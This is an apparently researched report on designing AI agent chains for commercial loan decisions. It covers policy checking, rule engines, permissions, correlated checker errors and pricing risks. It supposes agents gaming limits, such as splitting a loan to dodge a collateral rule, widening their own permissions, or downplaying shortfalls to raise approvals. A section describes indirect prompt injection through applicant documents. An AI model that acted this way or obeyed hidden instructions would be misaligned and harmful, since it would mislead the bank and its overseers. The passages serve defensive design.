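Voboril ran the extraction five times with Claude Opus 4.8, and each run produced 34 to 36 rules. Of the 37 distinct rules across the five runs, 33 (89%) appeared every time. These included all 16 rules that an expert had marked as critical and every rule that directly cited one of the bank's predefined policy exceptions.

The model therefore picks out much the same paragraphs each time, although five runs of one model can share a mistake. Voboril kept the 36 rules found in at least three runs and chose at random which run's version of each rule to use. That choice could change a loan decision if the versions differ, and Voboril reports how often each rule appeared but not whether its versions would decide the same loan the same way.

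An agent then checked each of the 36 rules separately against 11 real loan applications, for 396 checks in total. It marked 290 as compliant, 41 as policy exceptions, 38 as non-compliant and 25 as missing information, and asked for manual review in the other two. The bank already knew of 13 policy exceptions in these applications, and the agent flagged 11 of them.

In one of the two misses, the model recognised that the exception applied but returned "compliant" because the application already disclosed it. The model conflated whether an exception exists with whether the account manager has documented it, and a better design would give each question its own field. The other miss concerned covenants, which are promises a borrower makes to the lender, such as keeping its debt below a set ratio. Near its end, the application listed covenants from an earlier loan. The model could not determine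 which loan they belonged to and should have referred the application for that reason, but it failed to flag that the new loan had no covenants.

The checker also found problems that the bank's staff had overlooked, including an unmarked exception for missing collateral. In another case, it determined from a company's turnover that the full environmental and social questionnaire was unnecessary, but that a required shorter form was missing. The model also correctly flagged that its documents lacked an industry risk analysis, but this is weaker evidence because it had not received the full set, so the bank may have made no mistake.

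The checker flagged too much, returning a result other than "compliant" in 106 of the 396 checks, nearly ten per application. Some flags repeat one problem under several related rules, and most of the missing-information results refer to documents the checker could not open. Voboril prefers over-flagging to missed violations. That is reasonable as long as reviewers keep reading the flags, but a credit officer who gets ten on every loan and finds most of them groundless will start to skim.

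Nobody knows how many were groundless, because Voboril and an expert examined only selected findings. Every application in the test had at least one known exception, so the study gives no false-alarm rate for clean loans. The checker detected 11 of the 13 known exceptions, or 85%, but with so few cases a 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 96%. People had already noticed all 13, and the checker might do worse on exceptions that people miss.

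### Engine, model or both

In the Erste Bank prototype, a language model reads the rule and the application and judges whether the application complies. A rule engine would compare two stored figures, but a person or another program would first have to enter the £95,000. A hybrid design uses a language model to extract facts from documents and a rule engine to apply the rules to those facts.

Errors in a model's judgement add up quickly over many rules. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six models on 3,780 synthetic insurance claims with about 23 rules each. The best model judged 95.48% of individual rules correctly, but got every rule right in only 36.90% of claims. If errors were independent, the share of fully correct claims would be about 35% (0.9548^23). On a set of 36 rules like Erste Bank's, a model with the same accuracy and independent errors would get every rule right about 19% of the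 time.

When the researchers separately asked that model whether each claim should be paid, it answered correctly in 80% of cases. In 48% of all cases, it made the right decision but got at least one rule wrong, so a bank that tests only final decisions would miss many errors. Human experts who reviewed a sample judged a slightly smaller share of individual rules correctly (93.99%), but their mistakes were concentrated in a few claims, and they got every rule right in 92.46% of claims.

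*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) compared direct judgement with the hybrid design on American tax law. In the hybrid, a model translated the facts of each case into Prolog, a logic programming language, and a solver applied hand-coded rules. On yes-or-no questions that needed arithmetic, GPT-5 alone scored 98%. Its score fell to 85% when the researchers changed figures in the tax rules, and to 73% when they changed figures in both the rules and the cases. The hybrid with GPT-5 scored 95% on all three versions. On questions about concepts, such as who counts as a dependant, GPT-5 alone did better, scoring 90% to the hybrid's 81%.

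The fall seems to have happened partly because the models had seen the original test during training. A bank's confidential policy is unlikely to be in the training data, so a lender might see a smaller fall. But banks change their thresholds, and the hybrid handled that kind of change well.

A model's accuracy can change even when the policy does not. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on nested exceptions, where a requirement applies unless there is an exemption, and the exemption holds unless something else cancels it. Their company, Aethis, sells a rule engine, so it has an interest in the result. On 68 cases under an invented law about spacecraft crews, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 right in March 2026 and 67 in April, with no announced change of version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. By April, several leading models made no mistakes on the main insurance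 test, so the argument for a rule engine no longer depends on models failing at such rules.

Better instructions did not reliably help either. When Simpson and colleagues told Opus to consider each exemption independently, wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model wrongly approved 20 applicants, including some with 499 flight hours under a rule that required 500. The rule engine scored 100%, but that figure measures agreement with rules its own makers had encoded. In an outside test on 949 legal questions, the hybrid version got 94.8% right. On the six tasks the researchers had picked at random, its lead over two Claude models was not statistically significant.

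A rule engine also can't detect that a model has extracted the wrong figure. *Governing the Edge* (2026) describes a prototype for commercial insurance with ten coded rules. Breaking a "hard stop" rule sends the case to a person whatever the system's confidence score, while breaking a "warning" rule only lowers that score. The hard stops check figures extracted from the applicant's own submission, not from outside records, so the misread £105,000 valuation from the earlier example would get past them. Any figure that can trigger a hard stop should come from an independent source, or at least be checked a second time.

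For this bank the hybrid is the best default. A model can extract the facts, along with the source passage for each, and the engine can then make every comparison of figures and dates. Where a rule needs interpretation, a model can assess the case and refer it, but should not be able to pass it.

### Proving that an action follows the policy

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) places a checker between an agent and its tools. Developers write the policy in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs, and the checker examines every action before it happens. It allows an action only if some rule permits it, every requirement holds and no prohibition applies. If a needed fact is missing, it refuses the action. It can also test the order of events, so a bank could block any payout unless the same terms had already been approved.

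Sankar and colleagues tested the checker with five fairly small models on simulated customer service for shops, airlines and phone companies. The agents carried out at least 33 actions that the policy prohibited without the checker, and none with it. When the checker's refusals included an explanation, the share of tasks completed went from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

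The proof guarantees that decisions match the policy as written in Lean, but not that the Lean version matches the English one. A language model drafted the 45 rules and people corrected them. Sankar and colleagues say the proofs would not catch an error or omission made at that stage. The checker also examines only actions, so a letter quoting 7.0% instead of 8.0% would get through unless the bank made the rate a field in the sending action and wrote a rule for it.

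In *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance*, Hsia, Yu and Jiang (2026) used a language model to turn statutes and 87 enforcement cases from Taiwan's financial regulator into constraints for a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying every constraint or proves that none exist. The model produced correct code for 86.2% of the cases. But each case was a known violation, and when the solver found no violation, the system revised its encoding until it did. A bank can't do this when checking a new loan, because it doesn't know in advance whether the loan breaks the rules.

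The solver can also find the smallest change that would make a case legal. For the example loan, it could suggest lending £190,000 or raising the collateral to £100,000. The bank would have to word the second suggestion carefully, because the solver can't distinguish between the borrower pledging another £5,000 of equipment and someone adding £5,000 to the valuation.

Buyers should also ask where a product applies its formal rules. *VERAFI* (2025) generates formal financial rules but only includes them in the agent's instructions, so nothing stops the agent from ignoring them.

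### Words that change the result

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) gives a 45 mph speed limit as an example of a rule, while a duty to take reasonable care is a standard, because applying it takes judgement about the circumstances. Much financial regulation is closer to rules than to standards, and *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts it among the areas of law better suited to code. The paper also notes that lawmakers leave words such as "reasonable" and "material" vague so that the law can adapt to context.

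Rules that software can check often occur alongside rules that require judgment. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie and Rashi, 2026) translates two American rules for brokers into Lean. One requires controls on orders before they reach the market, and software can test an order against a credit limit. The other requires a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance. Software can confirm that a supervisor signed, but not that the system is reasonable.

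"Suitable" is difficult for the same reason. A bank can encode some signs that a loan is unsuitable, such as a term longer than the useful life of the machine it pays for. A loan could pass all those checks and still be unsuitable, so the software should be able to refer a loan for human review on suitability grounds but never clear it. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) goes further, saying no list of well-defined factors can capture such terms.

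Another problem with "fair value" is that it means different things in different rules. Under the UK's Consumer Duty, it concerns whether a price is reasonable for what the customer gets. In accounting, it is the price an asset would bring in an orderly sale, before selling costs. Suppose the bank's policy says only that staff must record collateral "at fair value", and the borrower is offering machinery. A buyer would pay £104,000 in an orderly sale, and selling costs of £9,000 would leave the £95,000 in the file. In a forced sale, the bank might keep only £76,000.

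| Reading of "fair value" | Collateral | Share of £200,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly sale, before selling costs | £104,000 | 52.0% | Pass |
| Orderly sale, after selling costs | £95,000 | 47.5% | Policy exception |
| Forced sale, after selling costs | £76,000 | 38.0% | Policy exception |

The division is correct in every row, and whether the loan passes depends only on the choice of reading. A language model asked for the fair value might pick one reading without mentioning the others. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes a similar point about an American judge who used ChatGPT to look for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", an approach that assumes there is one correct answer.

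The bank can settle this question because the collateral rule is its own. It could define the value as the valuer's estimate of what an orderly sale would raise after selling costs, taken from a report less than six months old. The check then becomes £95,000 / £200,000 = 47.5%, which is below the 50% threshold, so the offer is a policy exception. The bank can't settle the meaning of a vague word in legislation this way, because a court or regulator may read it differently.

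### Conflicting rules and new versions

Two rules can be reasonable separately but impossible for some loans to satisfy together. Suppose the bank requires £100,000 of collateral for a £200,000 loan but also has a rule against taking collateral from charities. It then can't lend a charity £200,000 without breaking one of the rules. Hsia and colleagues use their solver to look for contradictions, and it can identify which rules conflict. But a single test of the whole policy would miss this conflict, because loans to other borrowers can satisfy both rules. The bank has to use the solver to test each type of loan it wants to make.

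When rules conflict, the solver can't determine which one should apply, so the bank needs a written order of precedence, with law above policy and, usually, a specific rule above a general one. At Erste Bank, the local paragraphs take precedence over the group's, and Voboril entered the three replacements by hand. If the written order doesn't resolve a conflict, the system should refer the case to a person.

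Policy can also change while a case is open, so each new version needs a start date and a rule for open cases. Suppose the bank has offered the borrower £190,000, and before the borrower replies it raises the collateral threshold from 50% to 55%. The £95,000 of collateral would now support a loan of only £172,727. The bank may already be bound by its offer, so the old version should govern that offer until it expires, while undecided applications move to the new one. A change in the law takes effect on the date the law sets. If the bank instead lowered the threshold to 45%, the original £200,000 request would pass without an exception.

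A change to one paragraph of a policy can affect others. Voboril's extraction found 28 unexpected links between rules and policy exceptions, and many were valid because one paragraph referred to another that contained the exception. People are poor at spotting such effects from the text alone. In a user study by Vatsa and colleagues, reviewers of changes to cloud-access policies answered 39% of the hardest questions correctly unaided, and 93% with a readable summary of what the change would allow. Before a new version goes live, the bank should run both it and the old version on every open case and show the policy's owner which results change.

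If a language model extracts facts or applies rules, the policy's version number should also cover the model and its instructions. Otherwise, a supplier's update to the model could change which loans pass without changing the version number.

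## Dividing work and authority among the agents

A policy check protects the bank only if no agent can skip it, edit it or change the loan's terms after the check has run. The bank enforces this through permissions, which determine what records each agent can open, what tools it can call and what actions it can complete. An agent with no access to the approval system can't approve a loan, whatever its instructions are.

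### Who may read, calculate, write and commit

Most permissions in the chain are of four kinds: reading records, calculating figures, writing to the case record and committing the bank. For the example loan, the bank could assign them like this:

| Component | Reads | Calculates | Writes | Commits the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | This applicant's documents, the company register, the credit bureau | Nothing | The borrower's file | Never |
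| Default model | The file | The 2% and the 45% | Both estimates | Never |
| Pricing software | The estimates and the bank's own costs | The 8.0% | The price | Never |
| Rule engine | The file, the terms and the policy | Comparisons, such as £95,000 with £100,000 | The check results | Only plain loans below a set amount |
| Drafting agent | The file's fixed fields, the price and the check results | Nothing | The wording of the letter and memorandum | Never |
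| Credit officer | Everything | Anything the officer wants to recheck | The decision | Within the officer's authority |
| Payment software | The approved terms and the signed acceptance | Nothing | The loan account | Only on terms already approved |

Only one component may write any given figure. For example, the payment software takes the interest rate from the price record, not from the letter. If an agent finds a reason to doubt the price, it can attach a comment and request a new calculation.

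A language model shouldn't set the price, because its input would include the borrower's own description of the business and its answer could change with the wording. Two equally risky firms could then pay different rates because one wrote a better application. The pricing software changes the rate only when one of the rate's five parts changes. On this loan, each tenth of a percentage point is worth £200 a year, or £1,000 over the term.

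No agent should be able to widen its own limits. The bank can prevent an agent from editing its own instructions or giving itself a new tool by keeping those settings where no agent can write to them. But an agent could also start a second agent with broader access, or ask one that already has it to act on its behalf. A request passed between agents should therefore carry only the permissions of the agent that made it. Any increase should need approval from a person outside the lending team.

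An agent can also defeat the policy while staying within every limit. The collateral rule applies to loans above £150,000, so an agent could propose two loans of £100,000, and neither would need collateral. To prevent this, the rule engine has to apply the threshold to the total the bank has lent or offered to the borrower. An agent whose goal is to complete deals might split a loan this way without anyone suggesting it, which is one reason to test for such behaviour before launch.

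Agents can also conflict when they have different goals. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) at the Gradient Institute, warns that agents working towards separate targets can produce a poor result for the organisation as a whole. For instance, if the bank tunes its drafting agent to raise the share of loans approved, the agent may start to play down collateral shortfalls in the memorandum.

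### An underwriting experiment with 635 applications

The main evidence that dividing the work improves financial decisions comes from an experiment at Brigham Young University. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (Richardson, Meyers and colleagues, 2026) compared three systems that decided whether to accept, reject or refer small firms applying for business insurance. The researchers used a language model to write a 143-page underwriting guide covering 127 types of business, and created five applications for each type. People then reviewed the applications and the expected answers.

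One application of each type met every rule, and another openly broke one. A third required the system to combine facts. For example, a shop might lease 12,000 square feet and use half of it for groceries, when the guide allows less than 5,000 square feet for that use. The fourth omitted an important fact that the system could find in simulated outside records. The fifth also omitted an important fact, but nobody could find it, so the right answer was to refer the case to a person.

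The simplest system gave one model the application and fixed material from the guide. The second also used retrieval, searching the guide for relevant passages and adding them to the model's input. The third was a chain of three agents. The first agent decided the clear cases and passed on the rest. The next identified what was missing and looked for it in the guide or the outside records. The last combined the facts and returned the case for a decision. If the software couldn't read an agent's answer, it referred the case.

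| Applications | One model | With retrieval | Agent chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met every rule | 96.9% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Openly broke one rule | 84.3% | 83.5% | 81.9% |
| Required combining facts | 70.1% | 66.1% | 78.0% |
| Missing fact in outside records | 80.3% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| Missing fact nowhere to be found | 56.7% | 53.5% | 84.3% |
| All 635, GPT-5.2 | 77.6% | 76.9% | 86.5% |
| All 635, GPT-4o mini | 73.4% | 71.5% | 85.1% |

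The first five rows also use GPT-5.2. The chain's largest gain was on applications where the missing fact could not be found. This matters because a lender that doesn't refer such an application has to guess. The chain still decided 20 of those 127 cases without the information it needed.

On simple violations, the chain did slightly worse than the single model, by three applications out of 127. All three systems got more than 15% of these applications wrong, although the problem was explicit in each one. This is another reason to leave numerical limits to a rule engine.

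The chain with the small model also beat the single larger model, 85.1% to 77.6%. The design therefore mattered more than the choice between these two models, but the experiment doesn't show that separate agents caused the improvement. The chain made more searches, had access to outside records and took 4.7 seconds per application instead of 1.6. One model with the same records and a checklist might do as well, but Richardson and colleagues did not test that.

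*ToMAS* (2026), a study of coordination between agents, reviews earlier comparisons and concludes that simpler systems generally perform better when both have the same budget, though much of its evidence comes from software engineering. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a similar finding for single agents that have the same tools and documents as the group.

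The test also favoured caution. Its published totals imply that every application outside the compliant group should have been rejected or referred, so it contained no difficult case that deserved acceptance. A chain that tended to turn away good but complicated customers would not have scored lower for it. The applications and guide were synthetic, and the models are old (GPT-4o mini is from 2024 and GPT-5.2 from late 2025). A current model working alone might close some of the gap.

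The credit-assessment prototype MASCA also did better as a chain of agents than as a single agent, but both did worse than approving every applicant would have. In tests by Jajoo and colleagues, a single agent classified at most 45.5% of applicants correctly, a chain using one OpenAI model reached up to 53.5%, and a chain using two reached 60%. Their precision and recall figures imply that 132 of the 200 applicants were good risks, so approving everyone would have scored 66%.

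A bank should therefore have a specific reason for each agent it adds, beyond copying the job titles in a credit department. One good reason is that a task needs access the other agents shouldn't have. Another is that a check should be done by an agent that hasn't seen the earlier conclusion.

### One wrong set of accounts

Suppose the research agent opens the accounts of another company with a similar name. That company is stronger than the borrower, so the default model estimates a 1% yearly probability of default instead of 2%:

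0.01 × 0.45 × £200,000 = £900 a year, or 0.45% of the loan

With the other four parts unchanged, the price becomes:

4.5% + 0.45% + 1.0% + 1.1% + 0.5% = 7.55%

The borrower now pays £15,100 a year instead of £16,000. The bank loses £900 a year, or £4,500 over the term, and its expected margin falls from £1,000 a year to £100.

Every later check of the price passes. The default model gives the right estimate for the accounts it received, the pricing software adds the five parts correctly, and the letter matches the price record. An agent that compares the memorandum with the borrower's file finds no discrepancy, because both describe the wrong company. The rule engine still reports the £5,000 collateral shortfall, since the valuation was correct, but the credit officer may be more willing to grant an exception because the accounts look healthy.

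These checks miss the error because they only compare later records with the file and never check the file against the outside world. Reid and colleagues call this pattern a cascading reliability failure. In their invented example, a forecasting agent at a manufacturer misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. Other agents then order materials, reschedule the factory and book lorries for the larger number. Reid and colleagues argue that a human co-worker might question such a figure, while an agent typically accepts it and bases its own work on it.

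The bank can prevent the accounts error with two simple checks. Before the default model runs, ordinary software can compare the company registration number on the accounts with the one on the application, and the turnover in the accounts with the money arriving in the firm's bank account. The file should record the result of each comparison.

### Other ways chains fail

The most widely used classification of these failures comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They identified 14 kinds of failure by closely studying 150 records of multi-agent runs, then used a language model to help label more than 1,600 records from seven software frameworks. The failures fall into three groups: poor system design, failure of agents to coordinate (for example, ignoring what another agent has told them), and weak verification of the result.

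*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a study of agents that carry out investigations, puts misalignment at 32.3% of the failures in this classification and verification at 23.5%, which leaves 44.2% for design. These proportions may not hold for a bank, because the tasks were mainly coding, mathematics and general assistance, and the models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.

The groups still help decide where to put checks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches them to the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for deciding when the joint work is complete. In the example loan, the registration-number check belongs at the handoff from the research agent to the default model.

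Handoffs can also lose context. The £95,000 valuation might depend on the machinery passing an inspection next month. If the research agent passes on only the figure, the rule engine will use it without the condition. Agents may also use the same word differently. Reid and colleagues imagine a power-grid agent reporting that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. A communications agent takes this to mean "repaired" and tells residents to resume normal use, which causes a second blackout. In a loan file, "confirmed" could mean that a document exists or that an independent record agrees with it. The bank should define such words and record conditions in a separate field.

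A checker may also defer to an earlier agent. Reid and colleagues call this conformity bias and warn that agreement can grow as a claim passes from agent to agent, even if none of them has much evidence for it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes an earlier pilot in which reviewers who could see previous conclusions only confirmed them. The bank can reduce the risk by giving the checker the question and the source documents, and withholding the first agent's answer until the checker has recorded its own. If the two answers differ, the credit officer should see both. If the agents instead discussed the case until they agreed, the officer would not be warned that they had first disagreed.

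*Think Locally, Explain Globally* reports that agents using Gemini 3 Flash approved incorrect work in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The gap partly reflects how the researchers defined failure, since a run that ends in a wrong answer has usually passed a bad final check. It doesn't establish that better checking would have prevented the failures.

Adding a checker can make matters worse if people trust it too much. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) warns that superficial monitoring could make an unreliable system look trustworthy. For example, a file might look well checked because four agents approved it, even though they all read the same wrong accounts.

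### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives both the bank's instructions and the customer's documents as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Someone can therefore put instructions for the model in a document, possibly where a person wouldn't notice them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A research agent that followed such instructions might omit a debt from the file or mark an unverified figure as confirmed.

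The attack may look like an ordinary mistake. *LumiMAS* (2025), a system for monitoring groups of agents, links injected instructions to several failures in Cemri and colleagues' classification, including disobeying the task, drifting from the goal and withholding information from other agents. Staff who find that a debt is missing should therefore check the source document before attributing the omission to a model error.

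The bank can tell its agents to ignore instructions in documents, but it should design the system assuming this will sometimes fail. The research agent is the most exposed because it reads outside material. If it can't send email, approve loans or change any agent's settings, a successful attack can only corrupt the file.

The bank can then restrict what goes into the file. A rule engine that expects a number won't follow a sentence telling it to approve the loan. Free text is riskier, because an instruction copied into a summary can reach the next language model. The drafting agent should work from fixed fields. If the credit officer needs to read a passage, the system can quote it directly from the original document without passing it through another agent.

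Fixed fields don't stop false numbers, however. An applicant's document could lead the research agent to record debts of zero, which is a valid entry, so the bank should take the debt figure from the credit bureau. If a document appears to contain instructions for an AI, the whole case should go to a person.

### Two checkers that miss the same errors

Suppose the bank has two agents check whether the accounts belong to the borrower, and each misses 10% of wrong accounts. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the figure is higher:

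both miss = p² + φp(1 − p)

Here, p is the share of errors that each checker misses. The correlation φ (phi) is 0 if their misses are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same cases. At φ = 0.5:

0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.045 = 5.5%

Of 1,000 loan files with the wrong accounts, 55 would pass both checkers, compared with 10 if their errors were independent. At φ = 1, 100 would pass, because the second checker would catch nothing the first missed.

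These three papers measure how far language models' errors overlap. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gave 15 models the same true and false claims and measured how often pairs accepted the same false one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models from nine providers on general-knowledge, science and mathematics questions. The last column of the table below applies each measured correlation to two checkers that each miss 10%.

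| Measurement | Average correlation | Both would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues, text answers | 0.25 | 3.3% |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.38 | 4.4% |
| Kohli | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.46 | 5.2% |

The assumed φ of 0.5 is therefore a little pessimistic for an average pair, though some pairs exceed it. Kohli's pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. None of these tests used loan files, and two agents misled by the same document could be more closely correlated than any pair tested. The bank has to test its own pair by planting known errors in copies of old files and counting how many both checkers miss.

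Using better models may not stop agents from making the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more similar errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models still make fewer errors, but the errors they make are more likely to be shared.

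Adding more checkers helps less than their number suggests. A standard formula converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Kohli's nine models were equivalent to about two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, and the best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better. Some of the questions were ambiguous enough for people to disagree, so a panel should do better on clear factual checks. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

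The average correlation between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen extended the test to 67 models and found that all of them missed the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, while the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The estimate rests on just 17 problems, but a bank that wants to know how often all its checkers fail together should still count those cases directly.

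### What makes a second check useful

The weakest arrangement is to have a model check its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models check answers to questions about medical images without telling them who had written each answer. Every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written the answer itself, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those ratios, a model that accepted 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept 37% to 68% of its own.

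A second agent on the same model can still help if it works differently from the first. *VeriHarness* (2026) attributes the benefit to a narrower task, targeted searches of the source material, recalculation and checklists built from past failures. In the example loan, an agent whose only task is to find the borrower's registration number in the accounts could catch the error, even on the same model as the research agent. A more capable model could not catch it by rereading only the finished file.

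Adding a reviewer that runs on a different model can catch more errors, but the evidence is mixed. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude. Together, one review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so some of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a more capable reviewer. A cheap model from another company did no better than Claude. The study's records of the Claude reviews are also incomplete.

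Gorbett and colleagues studied the same question with classifiers that read the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% against 9.8%. With another type, that share was slightly higher for different families, at 8.9% against 8.4%.

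The formula shows why changing families achieves so little. For two checkers that each miss 10%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Lowering each checker's miss rate from 10% to 8%, with the correlation still at 0.36, has the same effect. A bank should therefore choose accurate checkers first and, among equally accurate ones, prefer those that make different mistakes. Chen found that such mixtures did better than similar models of the same quality.

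Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between a Google model and one from the company Writer, but found that the two gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

A different data source usually helps more than a different model, because it can remove the cause of an error that both models would make. Two models reading the wrong company's accounts may agree, but a rule engine can catch the mistake by comparing the registration number on the accounts with the one in the company register. If the rule engine missed 1% of wrong accounts and an agent independently missed 10%, together they would miss 0.1%.

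That independence depends on where the numbers come from. If the research agent copies the application's registration number into the field meant for the number in the accounts, the rule engine will compare the number with itself and pass every file. Separate software should read the number from the accounts document or fetch the accounts directly from the register.

The rule can also be wrong, and encoding it twice gives only partial protection. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), language models turned descriptions of programming tasks into formal specifications. When two specifications were both wrong, they had the same meaning 25.2% of the time if the models had written them in the same formal language and 21.9% of the time if they had used two different languages. On a second set of tasks, the rates were 10.1% and 5.7%.

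Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The bank can ask each checker separately about two opposite statements, such as "these accounts belong to the borrower" and "these accounts belong to another company". A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one. In tests on three datasets, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, this exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models in a pair had accepted. The test misses errors when both checkers accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. Two agents that have confused the borrower with a similarly named company could easily answer that way, so this test can't replace comparing registration numbers.

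## Checking prices for error, discrimination and collusion

A price can pass every check in the chain and still be wrong in a way the bank can find only by comparing many offers. The rule engine can confirm that the five parts of the 8.0% add up, but it can't detect that customers mostly accept the offers the bank has underpriced, that firms run by one ethnic group pay more than similar firms, or that the bank and its rivals have stopped competing on price.

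### Why customers accept the offers that are too cheap

Suppose the borrower asks three lenders for a quote. All three have the same costs, so the right rate for each is 8.0%. None knows the risk exactly, so each quote contains an error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. That is about the size of the earlier mistake, in which using another company's accounts lowered the rate by 0.45 points.

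Each lender prices correctly on average, but the borrower takes the lowest quote. The lowest of three draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 0.846 standard deviations below the mean:

0.846 × 0.5 = 0.42 points

The winning quote therefore averages 7.58%, which leaves 0.08 of the 0.5-point margin. On £200,000 that is about £150 a year instead of £1,000. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it gets worse as the borrower collects more quotes:

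| Lenders quoting | Average error in the lowest quote | Margin left | Margin on £200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 points | £1,000 a year |
| 2 | −0.28 points | 0.22 points | £440 a year |
| 3 | −0.42 points | 0.08 points | £150 a year |
| 5 | −0.58 points | −0.08 points | −£160 a year |

With five lenders, the winner loses money on a typical loan even though no lender's model is biased. The loss can be larger if the borrower knows something the lenders don't. For example, a firm about to lose its biggest customer will accept a rate that a healthier firm would turn down.

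If the lenders' errors had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they used the same model, the winning quote would be 0.30 points too low instead of 0.42. But comparing their quotes would not reveal the shared part of the error, because every lender would have made it.

To detect whether customers tend to accept the loans it has underpriced by mistake, a bank has to compare the errors in accepted and refused offers. If it averages the errors across all its quotes, it will find nothing wrong. The bank can take a sample of both groups, have someone price each loan again from separate data without knowing whether the customer accepted, and subtract the new price from the original. If accepted offers come out 0.3 points too low and refused ones 0.1 points too high, customers are taking up the bank's mistakes. The second price will contain errors too, but these only add noise unless the same research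 agent prepares the file both times. In that case, the test will miss whatever the agent misread.

More accurate estimates are the best remedy. Halving the standard deviation to 0.25 points would halve the loss to 0.21 points. The bank could also add a fixed amount to every quote, but this recovers only part of the loss. If its competitors don't do the same, the bank wins only when its error is large enough to outweigh the increase, so its errors on the loans it still wins are larger than before.

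### Why loan losses are a slow warning

A shop can find out from its accounts within weeks that it is selling below cost, but a lender may need years to find out that it has underpriced a loan, because the main cost of a loan is the chance of a default that has not happened yet. Underpricing would take especially long to discover in the example loan, because a weak firm could pay the interest for five years and then fail to repay the £200,000.

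Pricing errors are also hard to detect in small samples. If the true probability of default is 2% a year, 100 loans will produce three or more defaults in a year about a third of the time, so a bank that sees three can't tell whether the true rate is 2% or 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it would need to observe about 1,400 loans for a year each. A bank making 20 such loans a month would take almost three and a half years to collect the equivalent data, and by then it would have made about 820 loans at the wrong price. Defaults also cluster in recessions, so a few good years can make an underpriced portfolio look profitable.

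The share of customers who accept is a faster signal. If acceptances jump from 30% to 45% in a month when nothing else has changed, the bank may have become more popular, or it may have started making a new mistake. Comparing the accepted offers with a second price can show which. This check matters more with agents than with a conventional pricing model, because an update to the agent that reads the accounts could change every price overnight.

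The best-known case of the problem is Zillow, an American property website that began buying homes directly from their owners in 2018, with offers based on its own price forecasts, and then reselling them. Owners had reason to accept the offers that were too high, and they knew about damp walls and noisy neighbours that a pricing model could miss. In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close the business, called Zillow Offers, and cut about a quarter of its staff. It had written down the value of its homes by $304 million in the third quarter.

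People still dispute the cause. Zillow's management blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices, which had risen unusually fast and then slowed. Press reports said managers had raised offers above the model's figures to buy more homes and catch up with a competitor, which would make the failure more the result of a business decision than of the model. A shortage of builders also delayed repairs and resales. Rivals such as Opendoor faced the same market and stayed in business, so the market doesn't fully explain the failure. Nobody has published how much of the loss came from owners accepting mistaken offers. The case shows why a bank should keep the model's price and any manual change to it in separate fields, since otherwise it couldn't tell which of them had caused a loss.

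### Different treatment and unequal effect

Discrimination can take two forms. A bank can treat people differently, for example by charging a firm more because its director is Black. It can also apply one rule to everybody that affects some groups more than others. The collateral rule, for example, ignores who owns the firm, but it will turn away more firms from any group whose members own less property. American lawyers call the two forms disparate treatment and disparate impact, and British lawyers call them direct and indirect discrimination.

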